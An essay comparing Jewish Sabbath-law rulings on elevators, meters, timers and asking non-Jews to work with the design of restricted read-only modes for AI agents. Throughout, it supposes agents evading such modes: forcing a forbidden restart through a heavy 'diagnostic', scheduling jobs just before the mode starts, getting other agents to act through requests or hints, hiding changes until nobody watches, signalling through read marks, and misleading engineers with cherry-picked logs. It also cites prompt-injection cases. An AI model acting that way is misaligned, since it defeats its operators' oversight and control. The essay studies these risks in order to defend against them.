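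About six weeks later, a rabbinical judge of the Belz Hasidic community asked Elyashiv to reconsider. He argued that the stairs endangered the old and the sick, and that the ruling lowered the value of apartments on high floors. According to Ynetnews' *Rabbi Elyashiv to authorize Shabbat elevators*, those at the meeting that followed concluded that riding up does not increase the current, and Elyashiv was expected to permit the elevators for the elderly, the sick and pregnant women. The conclusion about current is plausible for a lightly loaded car with a counterweight, but not for a hydraulic elevator. Gray Matter IV cites an article that questioned whether the original announcement was credible.

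Whether people may use Sabbath elevators remains unsettled. Peninei Halakha's *Elevators* treats the lenient view as the main one but praises those who are strict. Heinemann tells healthy people to avoid Sabbath elevators but lets the elderly and infirm use them.

### Water meters that keep a record

Digital water meters are closer to an agent's situation because their side effect is a record. In the simplest design, flowing water turns a wheel that carries magnets, and a sensor counts the magnets as they pass. Opening a tap therefore opens and closes a circuit many times. According to Yeshiva.co, Zomet generally approves a different design, in which the flow only alters a current or magnetic field that is already present.

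Changing the number on the display is a separate problem because it resembles writing. Zomet required the display to count in steps of at least 100 litres, so that opening a tap usually doesn't change it. This moves the act from psik reisha to the first category, where the result may not follow. Dei'ah veDibur's *Digital Water Meter in Jerusalem Replaced by Gichon* called one model "the worst" because it registered every 70 millilitres.

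With the larger step, nobody knows which uses will change the display, but some certainly will. If people draw ten litres at a time, about one use in ten changes it, so a household that uses 400 litres over the Sabbath will still change it four times.

In a letter published as Dei'ah veDibur's *To Remove a Stumbling Block from our Community* (2012), Kanievsky, Karelitz and others rejected permissions based on this sort of uncertainty or on indirect causation. They called for meters whose electronics don't run on the Sabbath and which have an indicator to show this. Manufacturers were already making them. *Rabbonim Warn Against Chilul Shabbos Caused by Digital Water Meters* (Sever, 2012) prints an endorsement of a meter that the company Nisko had developed at a rabbi's request. Some meters become purely mechanical on the Sabbath and their electronics read the total afterwards, so the water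 company learns how much water the household used but not when.

Auerbach had been lenient here too. He considered the record permissible where the prohibition is only rabbinic, because he regarded it as an inevitable result that the person at the tap doesn't want.

Switching off the electronics can remove functions that people use. In a Hebrew article on approved water meters, Rabbi Shai Siminovsky of Zomet (2025) explains that meters made until 2021 didn't measure the flow rate on the Sabbath. A few people complained that they could no longer check for leaks. Newer meters therefore measure and display the flow on a fixed five-second cycle, whether or not anyone is using water. Opening a tap changes the number that appears but doesn't start any electrical operation. Siminovsky would have preferred to turn the display off, which would have satisfied the stricter authorities as well. He accepts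 the compromise because it lets the approved meter be the default in every home, including those of people who would never check how their meter works.

### Three rules for an agent's side effects

Three common side effects of reading resemble the rabbis' cases. Marking a message as read is like turning on the refrigerator light, because it happens immediately and every time. Slowing down other users is like starting the motor, because it depends on what else is happening at the time. Starting an extra server, which many hosting services do when traffic passes a threshold, is like the 100-litre display. Most requests don't trigger it, but one eventually will, and the customer pays for the server.

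An operator who wants to forbid such effects could write the rule in terms of what the agent intends, what it can foresee or what actually happens. Each version goes wrong somewhere:

| The agent must not cause | A case the rule handles badly |
|---|---|
| Effects it intends | An agent opens 300 unread messages to summarize them. It wanted only the summary, so it has complied, but the owner no longer knows which messages are new and misses an urgent one |
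| Effects it can foresee | Two agents run the same query, which locks a table of orders. Only the one that had read the manual has broken the rule |
| Effects that actually result | An agent asks for one short record, and its request happens to be the one that starts a new server. Another runs a reckless query at 3 a.m., when nobody is affected, and has complied |

The third rule is still the right test of whether the mode worked, because the operator cares about what happens to the server and the mailbox. But it gives the agent little guidance, since the agent can't know whether its request will cross the threshold. A rule about foresight is more useful while the agent is working. If the agent can foresee that a query will lock the orders table, it should stop and ask, even if the harness would let the query through. The rule should also require the agent to read the documentation first,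 so that it can't avoid the rule by staying ignorant.

### Why intention is a weak basis

Sabbath law can give intention a large role because the person keeping the Sabbath usually knows what he is trying to do. The rabbis still didn't accept every claim about intention. Someone who cuts off a chicken's head can't say he didn't mean to kill it. Psik reisha rules out such claims only when the result is certain.

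An agent could exploit that gap. Suppose it believes that the failing server needs a restart, which the mode forbids. It could run a "diagnostic" so heavy that the server will probably crash and restart. The crash isn't certain, and the stated purpose is to collect data, so the rule for dragging a bench would allow it. The operator could search the agent's written reasoning for the real purpose, but an agent doesn't always write down its reasons. Even an honest agent may have no definite answer to whether it wanted the crash, much as Halperin and Lev disagreed about what an elevator passenger wants.

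If an effect is excusable because it benefits nobody, it is also unclear whether the wishes of the agent, its operator or the system's owner should count. STAR-K's article reports, in a Hebrew note, Elyashiv's view that the small lights in an elevator's control room do benefit someone, because the building's owner wants them to work so that a technician can see whether anything is wrong. Likewise, an agent has no use for the access log it adds to, but the company that keeps the log does.

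### Removing the sensor

The designers of the meters that shut down on the Sabbath avoided these questions. If opening a tap creates no electronic record, it doesn't matter whether the person wanted one, whether it was certain, or whether Auerbach was right about unwanted results. An engineer can also test this by opening a tap and watching the meter, which is much easier than testing anyone's intention.

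A further reason, which doesn't apply to someone pouring a glass of water, is that an agent could send information by choosing which messages to open, just as it could by choosing the order in which it read the 200 company records. With 300 messages, the read marks could carry up to 300 bits. Letting the agent open messages without marking them as read would prevent this.

All three effects have engineering remedies. IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail on a server, can fetch a message without marking it as read, and the harness can restrict the agent to this method. The agent can run heavy queries on a separate copy of the database. The operator can give the agent's requests a fixed share of the existing servers and make them wait when that share is full, so that they never cause a new server to start. These remedies make the agent slower and its data slightly older, which is usually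 acceptable for an investigation.

The removal should be as narrow as STAR-K's treatment of the elevator scale. The mailbox owner still needs read marks, so the harness should suppress them only for the agent.

Some effects can't be removed in this way. If the agent has to examine the failing server itself, it will use some of that server's processor time. The operator then has to set a limit, such as 2% of the processor and one query at a time, and have the harness stop anything that exceeds it.

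## Actions set in advance: timers, and agents left running

An operator who switches an agent to read-only at 17:00 has to decide whether the mode applies to backups, reports and deployments that people had already scheduled for that evening. Observant households long ago settled a similar question about the Sabbath by allowing a timer set on Friday afternoon to turn off the lights at eleven that night.

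The permission to set actions in advance is much older than electricity. Broyde and Jachter quote Maimonides' rule that a person may start work on Friday even if it finishes on the Sabbath, because the law forbids only doing the work on the Sabbath itself. The person may also benefit from the result.

### The water mill

The Talmud makes an exception for water mills. Nobody may load one with wheat on Friday unless it will finish grinding before dark. In Schwartz's (2009) translation, *Babylonian Talmud Shabbat 18a*, the sage Rabba says this is "because it makes a sound". (Broyde and Jachter attribute this view to Rava.) Hadran's *Shabbat 18* explains that the public would hear the mill, and that this noise shows contempt for the Sabbath even though nobody is working. Rabbi Moses Isserles later added that people would say the owner was running the mill.

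Rav Yosef gave a different reason for the ban on the mill, that a person's tools must rest. According to Eretz Hemdah's *Shevitat Keilim*, the school of Shammai required possessions to rest, but the school of Hillel did not, and the law follows Hillel. If Rav Yosef's reason is right, the ban no longer applies, which is presumably why Broyde and Jachter count him among those who permit the mill.

Among medieval authorities, Maimonides sided with Rav Yosef, while the Rosh accepted the objection to noise. Joseph Caro's code permits the mill, but Isserles told Ashkenazi Jews to respect the objection to noise unless doing so would lose them money.

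An agent mode described as "read-only from 17:00" could bind only the agent and let other people's jobs carry on, as on Hillel's model, or it could freeze the whole system, as on Shammai's. An operator who wants an agent to look around safely needs the first, but one who suspects that something is corrupting the data probably needs the second.

### Why timers won acceptance

Broyde and Jachter record four objections to electric timers. First, a timer may do visible or audible work, like the mill. Second, it carries out the whole act on the Sabbath, whereas the old permission covered work that had begun before the Sabbath. Third, someone might adjust the timer. For a similar reason, the Talmud forbids placing a dish of water by a sparking flame on Friday, in case someone moves the dish on the Sabbath and puts out the fire. Fourth, some held that the permission applies only if nobody benefits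 from the work on the Sabbath, though this is hard to reconcile with Maimonides.

Rabbi Moshe Feinstein raised a further objection, comparing setting a timer to telling a non-Jew to do the work, according to Tradition's *Unpacking the Iggerot*. He permitted timers only for lights, because earlier authorities had sometimes allowed asking a non-Jew to light lamps. OU Torah reports his view that running other appliances by timer undermines the Sabbath, and that the ancient Sages would have banned it had they known of it. Yet in a 1972 responsum he had forbidden only adjusting a timer on the Sabbath, which implies that setting one beforehand was acceptable.

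Most authorities accepted timers. Broyde and Jachter quote the *Encyclopedia Talmudit*'s explanation that everyone knows people set timers before the Sabbath, so a lamp that comes on by itself no longer makes anyone look guilty. This answers the objection about appearances but not the one about work that starts on the Sabbath. Most authorities rejected that second objection. Noisy machines remain a problem, and Feinstein and Auerbach both forbade leaving a radio on, with or without a timer. *Timers On Shabbos* (Stein, 2025) treats cooking by timer as a separate issue.

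The argument from common knowledge has a practical use for agents. A deployment at 18:00, an hour into a read-only period, looks like a violation to anyone reading the log. If the log also records that an engineer approved the deployment at 14:10, and exactly what it would change, the reader can tell that the agent didn't decide on it during the read-only period.

### Adjusting a timer on the Sabbath

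Suppose a family has set the lights to go off at 23:00 but then wants to study until midnight. Rabbis first ask whether the family may touch the timer at all, and only then whether they may move the dial, because some objects are *muktzeh*, meaning that a person may not handle them on the Sabbath. Feinstein held that timers are muktzeh. Rabbi Binyamin Silber explained that they count as valuable objects, which owners put aside to avoid damaging them. Auerbach and Rabbi Ovadia Yosef replied that nobody has put aside a timer that is running the lights.

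If touching it is permissible, there are four possible changes:

| Change | More lenient positions | Stricter positions |
|---|---|---|
| Light on earlier | Yosef: permissible in case of need or for a religious duty | Soloveitchik: forbidden |
| Light on later | Nearly all: permissible | Auerbach: probably not if it means removing and reinserting a peg |
| Light off earlier | Yosef: permissible in case of need; Auerbach: permissible, since only rabbinic law is at stake | Soloveitchik: forbidden |
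| Light off later | Most: permissible | Some: forbidden, like adding fuel to a fire |

Authorities disagree about making a timed change come sooner because they define grama differently. Yosef relies on the delay between moving the dial and the light's response. Soloveitchik objects that the dial is already turning when the person touches it. Those who hold that grama requires acting in an unusual way also forbid adjusting the timer, since this is how people normally do it, but they would allow someone to put ice on a thermostat to turn on the heating.

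Auerbach thought the law was undecided between these accounts, so he accepted the risk of breaking a rabbinic rule but not a biblical one. According to Broyde and Jachter, that rules out making an incandescent lamp come on early. Peninei Halakha's *Timers* (2016) cites Auerbach as allowing even this in case of need.

Auerbach justified adjusting a timer to keep a light on longer by comparing it to closing a window. Everyone agrees that a person may close a window to stop the wind from blowing out an oil lamp, because he does nothing to the lamp. Opponents see the timer as part of the lighting system, like a container of oil attached to a lamp, from which nobody may remove oil. Peninei Halakha finds the lenient argument compelling. It ordinarily forbids making the timer switch sooner, but makes exceptions, such as for a sick person who can't sleep because the light will stay on for another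 two hours.

Most authorities are therefore more lenient about prolonging the present state, whether on or off, than about hastening a change. Peninei Halakha goes a little further and also permits shortening, or in effect cancelling, a change that hasn't happened yet. If the lights are off and due to be on from 10:00 until noon, a person may set them to go off at 11:00 instead. While the power is off, he may also turn off the lamp's own switch so that the timer never lights it.

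Other authorities are stricter. *Setting the timer on Shabbat* reports that Rabbi Amram Fried forbids moving a timer's hands even if nothing happens until later. OU Torah advises against even the permissible adjustments without a pressing need, and rules out adjusting digital timers at all.

### The 2026 debate about agents

In March 2026, Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* discussed a question that had gone viral on X, whether a Jew may let an AI agent run over the Sabbath if the last prompt was on Friday afternoon. Dani Pattiz, a student at the Reform movement's seminary, thought it was allowed, because religious Jews may set up electronic devices in advance. Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who wrote the Conservative ruling on electricity, cited the Talmud's example of farmers who opened channels before the Sabbath so that water would flow to their fields. He acknowledged the argument that machines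 don't have to rest. But Axios added that the practice could look like a violation, which might be reason enough for an observant Jew to avoid it.

A journalist writing in the Jewish newspaper J. had an agent that collected news articles for him seven days a week. He wondered whether he should have paused it on Saturdays, but found almost nobody to ask.

Avraham had considered programmed robots years earlier, in *Computer program as a Sabbath gentile*, and saw no difference between them and a Sabbath clock. He argued that the ban on asking a non-Jew to work doesn't extend to machines, and that the person programs the robot before the Sabbath anyway. He added that the rule against work that makes noise or attracts attention still applies.

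In a podcast episode, *AI Agent or Robot Perform Work for Me on Shabbos?*, Rabbi Yosef Braun, of the rabbinical court in Crown Heights, a centre of the Chabad movement, asked whether "noise" means physical sound or public awareness that work is going on. A coding agent is silent, but if it publishes changes under its owner's name every twenty minutes, his colleagues may assume that he is working. The argument from common knowledge, used in favour of timers, won't apply to him until people generally expect such changes to come from an agent.

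A symposium at Herzog College in Jerusalem on 10 May considered whether an agent is more than a tool. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices?* reports that Daniel Turgeman discussed whether neural networks could be conscious, which bears on how Sabbath law treats them. If a smart home acts of its own accord, perhaps nobody has broken the Sabbath, or perhaps its owner must let it rest, since the Torah requires rest for "your ox and your donkey". The second possibility would bring back something like Shammai's rule, but for a different reason, because the home would be treated like an animal and Hillel's school exempted tools but not animals.

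None of this is a settled ruling. Dvir Amar (2026, in Hebrew) reported that when the Zomet Institute trained its first class of rabbis in technology, the course listed AI among future issues.

SHABBAT.md is a text file that a programmer puts in the main folder of a software project to state what a coding agent may do on the Sabbath and festivals, though the file can't make the agent comply. Product Hunt's *Shabbat.md* calls it "a contract between you and your agent" for times when the owner can't supervise, including times when the agent must rest too. Lack of supervision is also a practical concern for people who leave agents running but don't keep the Sabbath.

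### Fixing an act, a rule or a goal

Avraham's comparison works for a robot that someone has programmed in advance, but it is less convincing for an agent that receives only a goal. Fortune (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as saying that by morning a user's agent may have read a thousand pages, organized files, drafted three project plans and booked travel. A user who only asked for help with a trip before going to bed did not choose the flight that the agent booked.

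| What the person fixes beforehand | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An act | A lamp goes off at 23:00 | Nothing, unless the timer fails |
| A rule | An air conditioner starts whenever the room is above 27°C | The temperature |
| A goal | An agent must "keep the website working" | Which acts, on which systems, and when |

An owner who sets a fixed act or rule can work out beforehand what will happen in each case, but an owner who sets a goal leaves the agent to decide that during the restricted period. The difference may or may not matter in Sabbath law, but it should matter to an operator. A restricted mode exists to limit the agent's choices, so approval of a goal at 16:00 can't justify a change that the agent chooses at 19:00.

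Greenberg reached a similar conclusion at home. *I let a kosher lobster run my Shabbat automations* describes how he uses the agent platform OpenClaw to manage his refrigerator and air conditioning. He first let the language model decide when to switch the refrigerator into Sabbath mode, but concluded that this was "a bad idea" because the model could get an unusual date wrong. Ordinary scripts now do the switching, and the agent answers questions and carries out explicit commands. Before the Sabbath, the air-conditioning script checks the weather forecast and queues fixed on and off times, which someone can inspect before the Sabbath begins.

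A software job should count as a preset action only if its time, target and content are all fixed. "Deploy the newest version at 18:00" doesn't qualify even though its time is set, because anyone who adds code at 17:45 changes what the job will do. Naming the version, as in "deploy version 4.2.1 at 18:00", avoids this problem. The harness can also store a digital fingerprint of the content when a person approves it, and block the job if the fingerprint no longer matches.

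The approval must also come from a person. An agent that learns at 16:50 that read-only mode begins at 17:00 could schedule a server restart for 17:30. It would be acting before the period, like someone who sets a timer on Friday, but the restart would bypass the mode. The harness should hold any job that the agent created and no person approved.

### Running, pausing or cancelling

Letting approved jobs run is the simplest choice. A deployment that an engineer scheduled for 18:00 would happen without the agent, so it isn't the agent's effect. But the agent can't repair anything if the job fails, so someone else has to be available.

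Pausing an agent suits an owner who wants everything quiet. *feat* (jonazri, 2026) proposed a Sabbath mode for NanoClaw, an open-source agent. From sunset on Friday, the agent would start no scheduled tasks and store incoming messages, then send a recap when the Sabbath ended. An automated review found that if the file of Sabbath times became corrupted, the program would report that no schedule existed and keep working. The developer closed the proposal in April. An agent should instead stay restricted when it can't tell when the mode is supposed to end.

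The proposal's checks also stop new work from starting, but a task that is halfway through at sunset needs a separate rule.

Cancelling a scheduled job is sometimes necessary. When a festival begins just as the Sabbath ends, Greenberg's system has already queued a job to take the refrigerator out of Sabbath mode. If that job ran, the refrigerator would briefly leave the mode and then return to it, so the festival script deletes the job. But after a cancellation, someone has to remember to schedule the work again, and if the job was half finished, the completed part may have to be undone.

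### Half a migration at 17:00

Suppose an online shop is moving 1.2 million customer records to a new database at 15,000 a minute. The migration began at 16:20, and the agent's read-only mode runs from 17:00 to 07:00. By 17:00, 600,000 records have moved, and the rest will have moved by 17:40. A new version of the shop's software, which reads only the new database, is due to go live at 18:00, after a short step that recopies any records customers have changed since the first copy.

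The migration works in batches of 15,000 and prevents customers from editing the records in the current batch. The choices at 17:00 have very different results:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Let both jobs run | The new version goes live at 18:00 with every customer's record |
| Pause only the migration | The new version goes live without 600,000 customers |
| Pause both immediately | Up to 15,000 customers can't edit their details until 07:00 |
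| Pause both after the current batch | The old version runs normally overnight |
| Cancel both and clean up | The old version runs normally, but someone has to delete 600,000 copied records |

Pausing only the migration does the most damage, although it seems cautious because it stops the job that is changing data at that moment. The two jobs depend on each other, so the operator has to decide what to do with them together.

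If an engineer has approved both jobs and is on call, it is best to let them run. If nobody is available, or if the operator began the mode because the data looked wrong, the harness should pause both after the current batch. It would have been better to decide this before 17:00. At 16:00, the harness could send the operator a list of every job that is running or due before 07:00, showing which depend on each other and where each can safely stop. Households similarly check the lights and the hotplate on Friday afternoon.

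### Only later or smaller

A read-only agent might discover at 17:50 that the new version has a serious bug. In the simplest design, it can only report the bug, and someone may not read the report in time. The timer rulings suggest, by analogy, allowing edits during the mode that delay or narrow a preset action, but not edits that bring it forward or enlarge it.

Let a job start at time t and make a set of changes E. An edit that moves it to t′ and makes the changes E′ instead is acceptable only if

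t′ ≥ t and E′ ⊆ E.

Turning a light on later satisfies the first condition, and leaving it on for one hour instead of two satisfies the second. Cancelling is the extreme case, in which E′ is empty. The agent may therefore postpone the 18:00 deployment, but it may not move it to 17:55 or add a server to it.

The rule would stop an agent from using the edit to bring in a new change, but it wouldn't make every edit safe. Delay does harm in several situations:

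- **The job ends something.** If a job is due to reopen the shop after maintenance at 19:00, delaying it keeps the shop closed. Under the timer rulings this merely prolongs the present state, but the operator loses sales.
- **The job has a deadline.** Suppose the certificate that lets browsers trust the website expires at 21:00, and the renewal is due at 20:00. If the agent delays the renewal until 07:00, visitors see security warnings for ten hours.
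- **Another job needs it first.** Delaying the migration but not the deployment satisfies both conditions and still loses half the customers.
- **The job repeats.** If an hourly job waits from 18:00 onwards, thirteen runs have built up by 06:00. For a bank import, each run may matter. For a reminder email, customers would receive thirteen copies at once, so it is better to skip the missed runs, as skills.sh's *shabbat aware scheduler* does with recurring tasks.

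Narrowing can also cause harm, because some sets of changes are safe only when all of them happen or none do. A deployment that reaches three of five servers leaves customers switching between two versions, and a payment job that debits one account without crediting another is worse than no payment.

An agent that can choose a job's new time, or which of its changes go through, can also steer the result. It could postpone a risky job until 03:00, when nobody is watching, or let through only the changes it prefers. The harness should therefore offer only one operation, which holds a whole job until the mode ends. Each job's owner should mark in advance whether the job can wait that long. When the harness holds a job, it should also hold any jobs that depend on it. If a job can't wait, the agent should alert the operator and leave the job unchanged.

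Even this hold is an external effect, because without the agent the deployment would have gone ahead. A no-side-effects mode must either list the hold as an exception or leave it out. The old worry that someone might adjust a timer is a reason to leave it out by default, since it gives the agent one more way to affect the outside world. The hold is worth adding when a bad deployment would do much more harm than a late one and nobody will be awake to stop it.

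## Acting through other people and other machines

An agent that isn't allowed to postpone the 18:00 deployment could still ask the deployment team's agent to postpone it, or send an engineer a message that prompts her to. Sabbath law has detailed rules about getting someone else to do forbidden work, because observant Jews have long lived among people who don't have to follow it.

### Asking a non-Jew to work

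A Jew may not tell a non-Jew to do forbidden work on the Sabbath. Maimonides applies this even if the request comes before the Sabbath and the Jew needs the result only afterwards (his chapter on the subject is on Sefaria). The ban is rabbinic, and authorities explain it differently.

One explanation concerns speech. Isaiah tells people to honour the Sabbath by not pursuing their own affairs. The *Shulchan Aruch*, quoted in Hadran's *Amira Le Nokhri BM 90a* (2024), infers from this that people should speak differently on the Sabbath than on weekdays, and giving orders to a worker is weekday speech.

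The other explanation is agency, the principle that what a person's agent does counts as the person's own act. Strictly, a non-Jew can't be a Jew's agent, and nobody can appoint an agent to do wrong. The medieval commentator Rashi therefore held that the rabbis treated the non-Jew as an agent only in order to be strict. Eretz Hemdah's *The Fundamental Prohibition of Telling a Non-Jew to Perform Melacha* shows where the two explanations lead to different results:

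| Request | Objection based on speech | Objection based on agency |
|---|---|---|
| On Friday, for work on the Sabbath | No | Disputed |
| On the Sabbath, for work on Monday | Yes | No |
| By telephone from Israel on a weekday, to an employee abroad for whom it is still the Sabbath | No | No |

Later codes forbid both the Friday request and the request about Monday, so neither explanation is enough on its own. Maimonides gave a third explanation, that people who get used to having work done for them will take the Sabbath lightly and end up doing the work themselves.

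Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Prohibition of Amira Le-Nochri Instructing a Gentile to Perform Prohibited Melakhot* notes that the Talmud also considers requests unrelated to the Sabbath, such as telling a non-Jew to muzzle an ox while it threshes. A rule about Sabbath speech can't explain these cases, and agency doesn't explain them well either, since many medieval authorities objected only if the ox or the grain belonged to a Jew. The article suggests that the Jew may be at fault for causing the work, which is closer to what an operator cares about.

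### Benefiting from the work

A Jew may not benefit on the Sabbath from work that a non-Jew did for him, even if he never asked for it. He may use the light of a lamp that a non-Jew lit for the non-Jew's own use. A Jew's animal may eat grass that a non-Jew cut for his own animal, but only if the two men don't know each other, because an acquaintance might cut extra for the Jew's animal.

Even after the Sabbath, the Jew has to wait as long as the work would have taken before benefiting from it. Maimonides explains that people would otherwise have work done on the Sabbath so that it was ready at nightfall, and the wait removes that advantage. In an example from The Jewish Press (2013), a mechanic spends the whole Sabbath repairing a car, and its owner may not use it until Sunday. The rule is looser when the work only adds to a benefit the Jew already had, as when someone turns on more lights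 in a lit room.

### Hints

Authorities disagree about whether a hint is a request. The Bach, a seventeenth-century commentator, allowed hints even on the Sabbath. People used to hint, for example, by telling a servant to wipe his nose when they wanted him to remove the ash from the candle. The Bach reasoned that a listener who works out what someone needs and chooses to help is not that person's agent. Isserles forbade hinting on the Sabbath that someone should do work that day.

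The *Magen Avraham*, another commentary, forbids a code phrase because it is a disguised order, but allows a person to describe a situation. Modern codes of Jewish law follow this distinction. For example, a person may say that he can't read a letter while it is sealed, and the non-Jew may then open it. The *Arukh HaShulchan* is more lenient and accepts both the remark about the nose and "I am very cold".

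Someone asked Rabbi Avraham about a bolder method, in which a Jew explains to a non-Jew exactly which button the Jew is not allowed to ask him to press. In *Hinting to a Gentile on the Sabbath*, Avraham replied that many people do this. He thought that whether it counts as a request depends on whether a statement's meaning lies in its words or in what the listener understands.

### The vending machine

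In the early twentieth century, rabbis debated whether a Jew may leave a vending machine running on the Sabbath for non-Jewish customers. Opponents said the owner would be a party to a sale that takes effect on the Sabbath. Supporters replied that the owner had set everything up beforehand and that the customer starts each sale. The lenient view prevailed, and many later authorities extended it to online shops. Some objected that an online seller stays involved until the goods have shipped.

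A restricted agent could be the customer or the owner of such a machine. If it rents a new server through a self-service page, it is the customer, and it has started the transaction even though the hosting company built the page. If it set up a program before 17:00 that restarts the database whenever anyone asks, it is the owner. Under the lenient reasoning, each restart would be the act of whoever asked for it. An operator should instead treat the program like a scheduled job that no person has approved, and switch it off when the mode begins.

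### Nevins, Barmash and Avraham on machines

Conservative Judaism's law committee approved Nevins's (2019) ruling on smart machines, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, 18–0 in June 2019. The ruling starts from the rule that an agent who does wrong on someone's instructions is himself liable. Two Talmudic sages limited this rule. Ravina applied it only to agents whom the law binds, and Rav Sama only to agents who could have refused. Their counterexample is a courtyard, which can acquire objects for its owner but cannot choose what people put in it. Nevins treats today's machines like the courtyard, so a person remains responsible.

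That suggests a smart machine is just a tool in its user's hand. But a machine that plans its own route also resembles a loaded donkey. Nachmanides observed that such a donkey walks of its own accord, unlike an ox under a yoke. Nevins therefore takes an intermediate position. He holds that typing instructions to a machine on the Sabbath breaks biblical law, because he counts typing as a form of writing. Speaking to a machine, or passively letting it start work on one's behalf, breaks only the mildest rabbinic prohibition, which illness, frailty or human dignity can override. A person may arrange the work beforehand if it doesn't undermine the Sabbath.

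Nevins also considers the difference between a direct request and an indirect remark. Many observant Jews would accept coffee from a non-Jewish friend who had heard them say they would like some, and a voice-activated coffee machine could respond to the same remark. Nevins warns that if such remarks were simply permissible, people could summon cars, order goods and run a business without technically doing anything forbidden.

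Barmash (2019), in *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins*, starts from who is working and for whose rest, rather than from the wording of a request. Deuteronomy says that servants must rest as their masters do, yet Jews have often had to rely on non-Jews' work. If machines become sophisticated enough, Barmash would draw on that history to write guidelines meant to let people benefit from Sabbath rest.

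Avraham, who compared robots to Sabbath clocks, adds that neither agency nor the rule about speech applies to a robot programmed in advance. But he forbids operating a smart home by voice on the Sabbath itself. He and Nevins therefore reach similar results. However, Avraham doesn't address Maimonides' worry about taking the Sabbath lightly, which could apply as easily to a household full of robots as to one full of servants.

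One part of Nevins's reasoning would be dangerous in a specification for agents. If a machine's independence reduces its user's responsibility, a restricted agent could reduce its own responsibility by delegating to a more capable agent without specifying the method, even though the operator's server would still restart.

### A rule for requests to other programs

A restricted mode should cover whatever another program does at the agent's request. Let M be the set of actions that the mode permits, and R the set that the recipient may normally perform. At the agent's request, the recipient may perform only

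M ∩ R,

the actions that belong to both sets. Suppose the agent may read logs and list processes, while the deployment agent may read logs, restart servers and release software. When the restricted agent asks, the deployment agent may only read logs. If it passes the request to a third program, that program's permissions narrow the set again.

Security researchers recommend the same principle. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that authority should only shrink as it passes from a person through one or more agents to a tool. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that a cryptographic record should trace the authority at every step to a person who granted it.

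The rule also has to cover hints. Suppose the agent writes "The database is unresponsive, and a restart usually fixes this" in a channel that an automated repair agent watches. The message is a description, not an order, so by analogy the *Magen Avraham* would permit it. But the repair agent will restart the database. The test should therefore be whether a program will act on the message without a person deciding, however the message is worded. Otherwise, agents banned from making requests would learn to phrase them as observations.

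The waiting rule suggests that the harness could also discard whatever the agent learns by getting another program to make a forbidden change. This stops the evasion from improving the agent's results, though it won't undo a change such as a restart, and it will deter only an agent whose choices depend on what it expects to gain.

None of this works unless the recipient's harness enforces the limit. An operator can arrange that for agents within the same company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a company loses this control once its agents deal with other organizations' agents. If an agent asks a supplier's agent for the price of 500 batteries, the supplier's agent might reserve them. The asking agent's harness should block such conversations unless the operator knows how the other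 agent responds.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for his output, the compiler overwrote it.

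Hardy thought the compiler's code was correct. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permissions, and could not specify which one it was using. His solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file and would have none for the billing records. Similarly, a deployment agent that used only the permissions attached to a request could not restart a server for a read-only agent, which has no restart permission to attach.

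A language model is easier to mislead than a compiler because it doesn't reliably separate instructions from the data it reads. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a second agent. An instruction hidden in the contract could get either agent to use its access for somebody else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, recommends thinking of such attacks as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the traditional fixes don't apply to language models. But a harness can withhold a permission whether or not the model detects the hidden instruction.

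A read-only agent can itself be the deputy. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show all employees' salaries. Answering would change nothing, but it would disclose every salary, so the agent should read with the permissions of the person asking.

### When a person acts on the advice

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. Good advice can also meet these conditions, such as when a read-only agent recommends a restart it isn't permitted to perform and an engineer with permission performs it.

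Since such advice is the purpose of a read-only agent, the definition of an external effect makes an exception for what the operator freely decides to do about it. But "freely" needs a test, or an agent could use a hurried engineer the way it uses a script. Ravina and Rav Sama's questions are a good start. An engineer has rules of her own and can refuse, while a job that runs every file in a folder is like the courtyard. The operator also needs to know whether she understood what she was agreeing to, and whether the agent was supposed to be advising her at all:

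| Question | The person's decision | The agent's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Did she know what the change would do? | The report says that a restart will disconnect 300 customers for thirty seconds | The report supplies a long script and says only that it fixes the problem |
| Could she refuse? | She has an hour and may leave the server alone | The system treats ten seconds of silence as consent |
| Does she have limits of her own? | She may restart servers but needs a colleague's approval to delete data | She is an intern who happens to have the administrator's password |
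| Was the agent supposed to advise her? | She asked for recommendations | The agent found her name in the staff directory |

If any answer falls in the right-hand column, the change should count as the agent's. The same questions apply when the agent submits a code change for approval.

An agent could pass these tests and still mislead the engineer with true statements, for example by quoting only the log entries that favour a restart. Under Jewish law, according to Nevins, someone who sends another person to do wrong remains morally culpable even when the messenger is liable. Likewise, a specification should make honest and complete reporting a separate requirement, regardless of who is responsible for the restart.

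Testers can check whether people are really deciding. On a copy of the system, they can give engineers a mixture of sound and unsound recommendations and calculate

D = P(she acts, if the advice is sound) − P(she acts, if the advice is unsound).

If engineers carry out 90% of the sound recommendations and 10% of the unsound ones, D is 0.8, and their judgment makes a large difference. If they carry out 90% and 85%, D is only 0.05, and the agent can get most unsound changes made by recommending them. Engineers who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual, so D may be lower in ordinary work. When D is low, the operator can have the agent report its findings without recommending a change, or require a second engineer to check the evidence before anyone acts.

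## Instructions, labels, permissions and isolation: how agent modes are enforced

Listing the actions a restricted agent may take or request does not by itself stop the agent from taking others. The four main ways to enforce the limits are to instruct the model, label each tool by its effects, withhold tools and credentials, and isolate the agent's environment. Each method depends less on the model's compliance than the one before it.

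### The Replit code freeze

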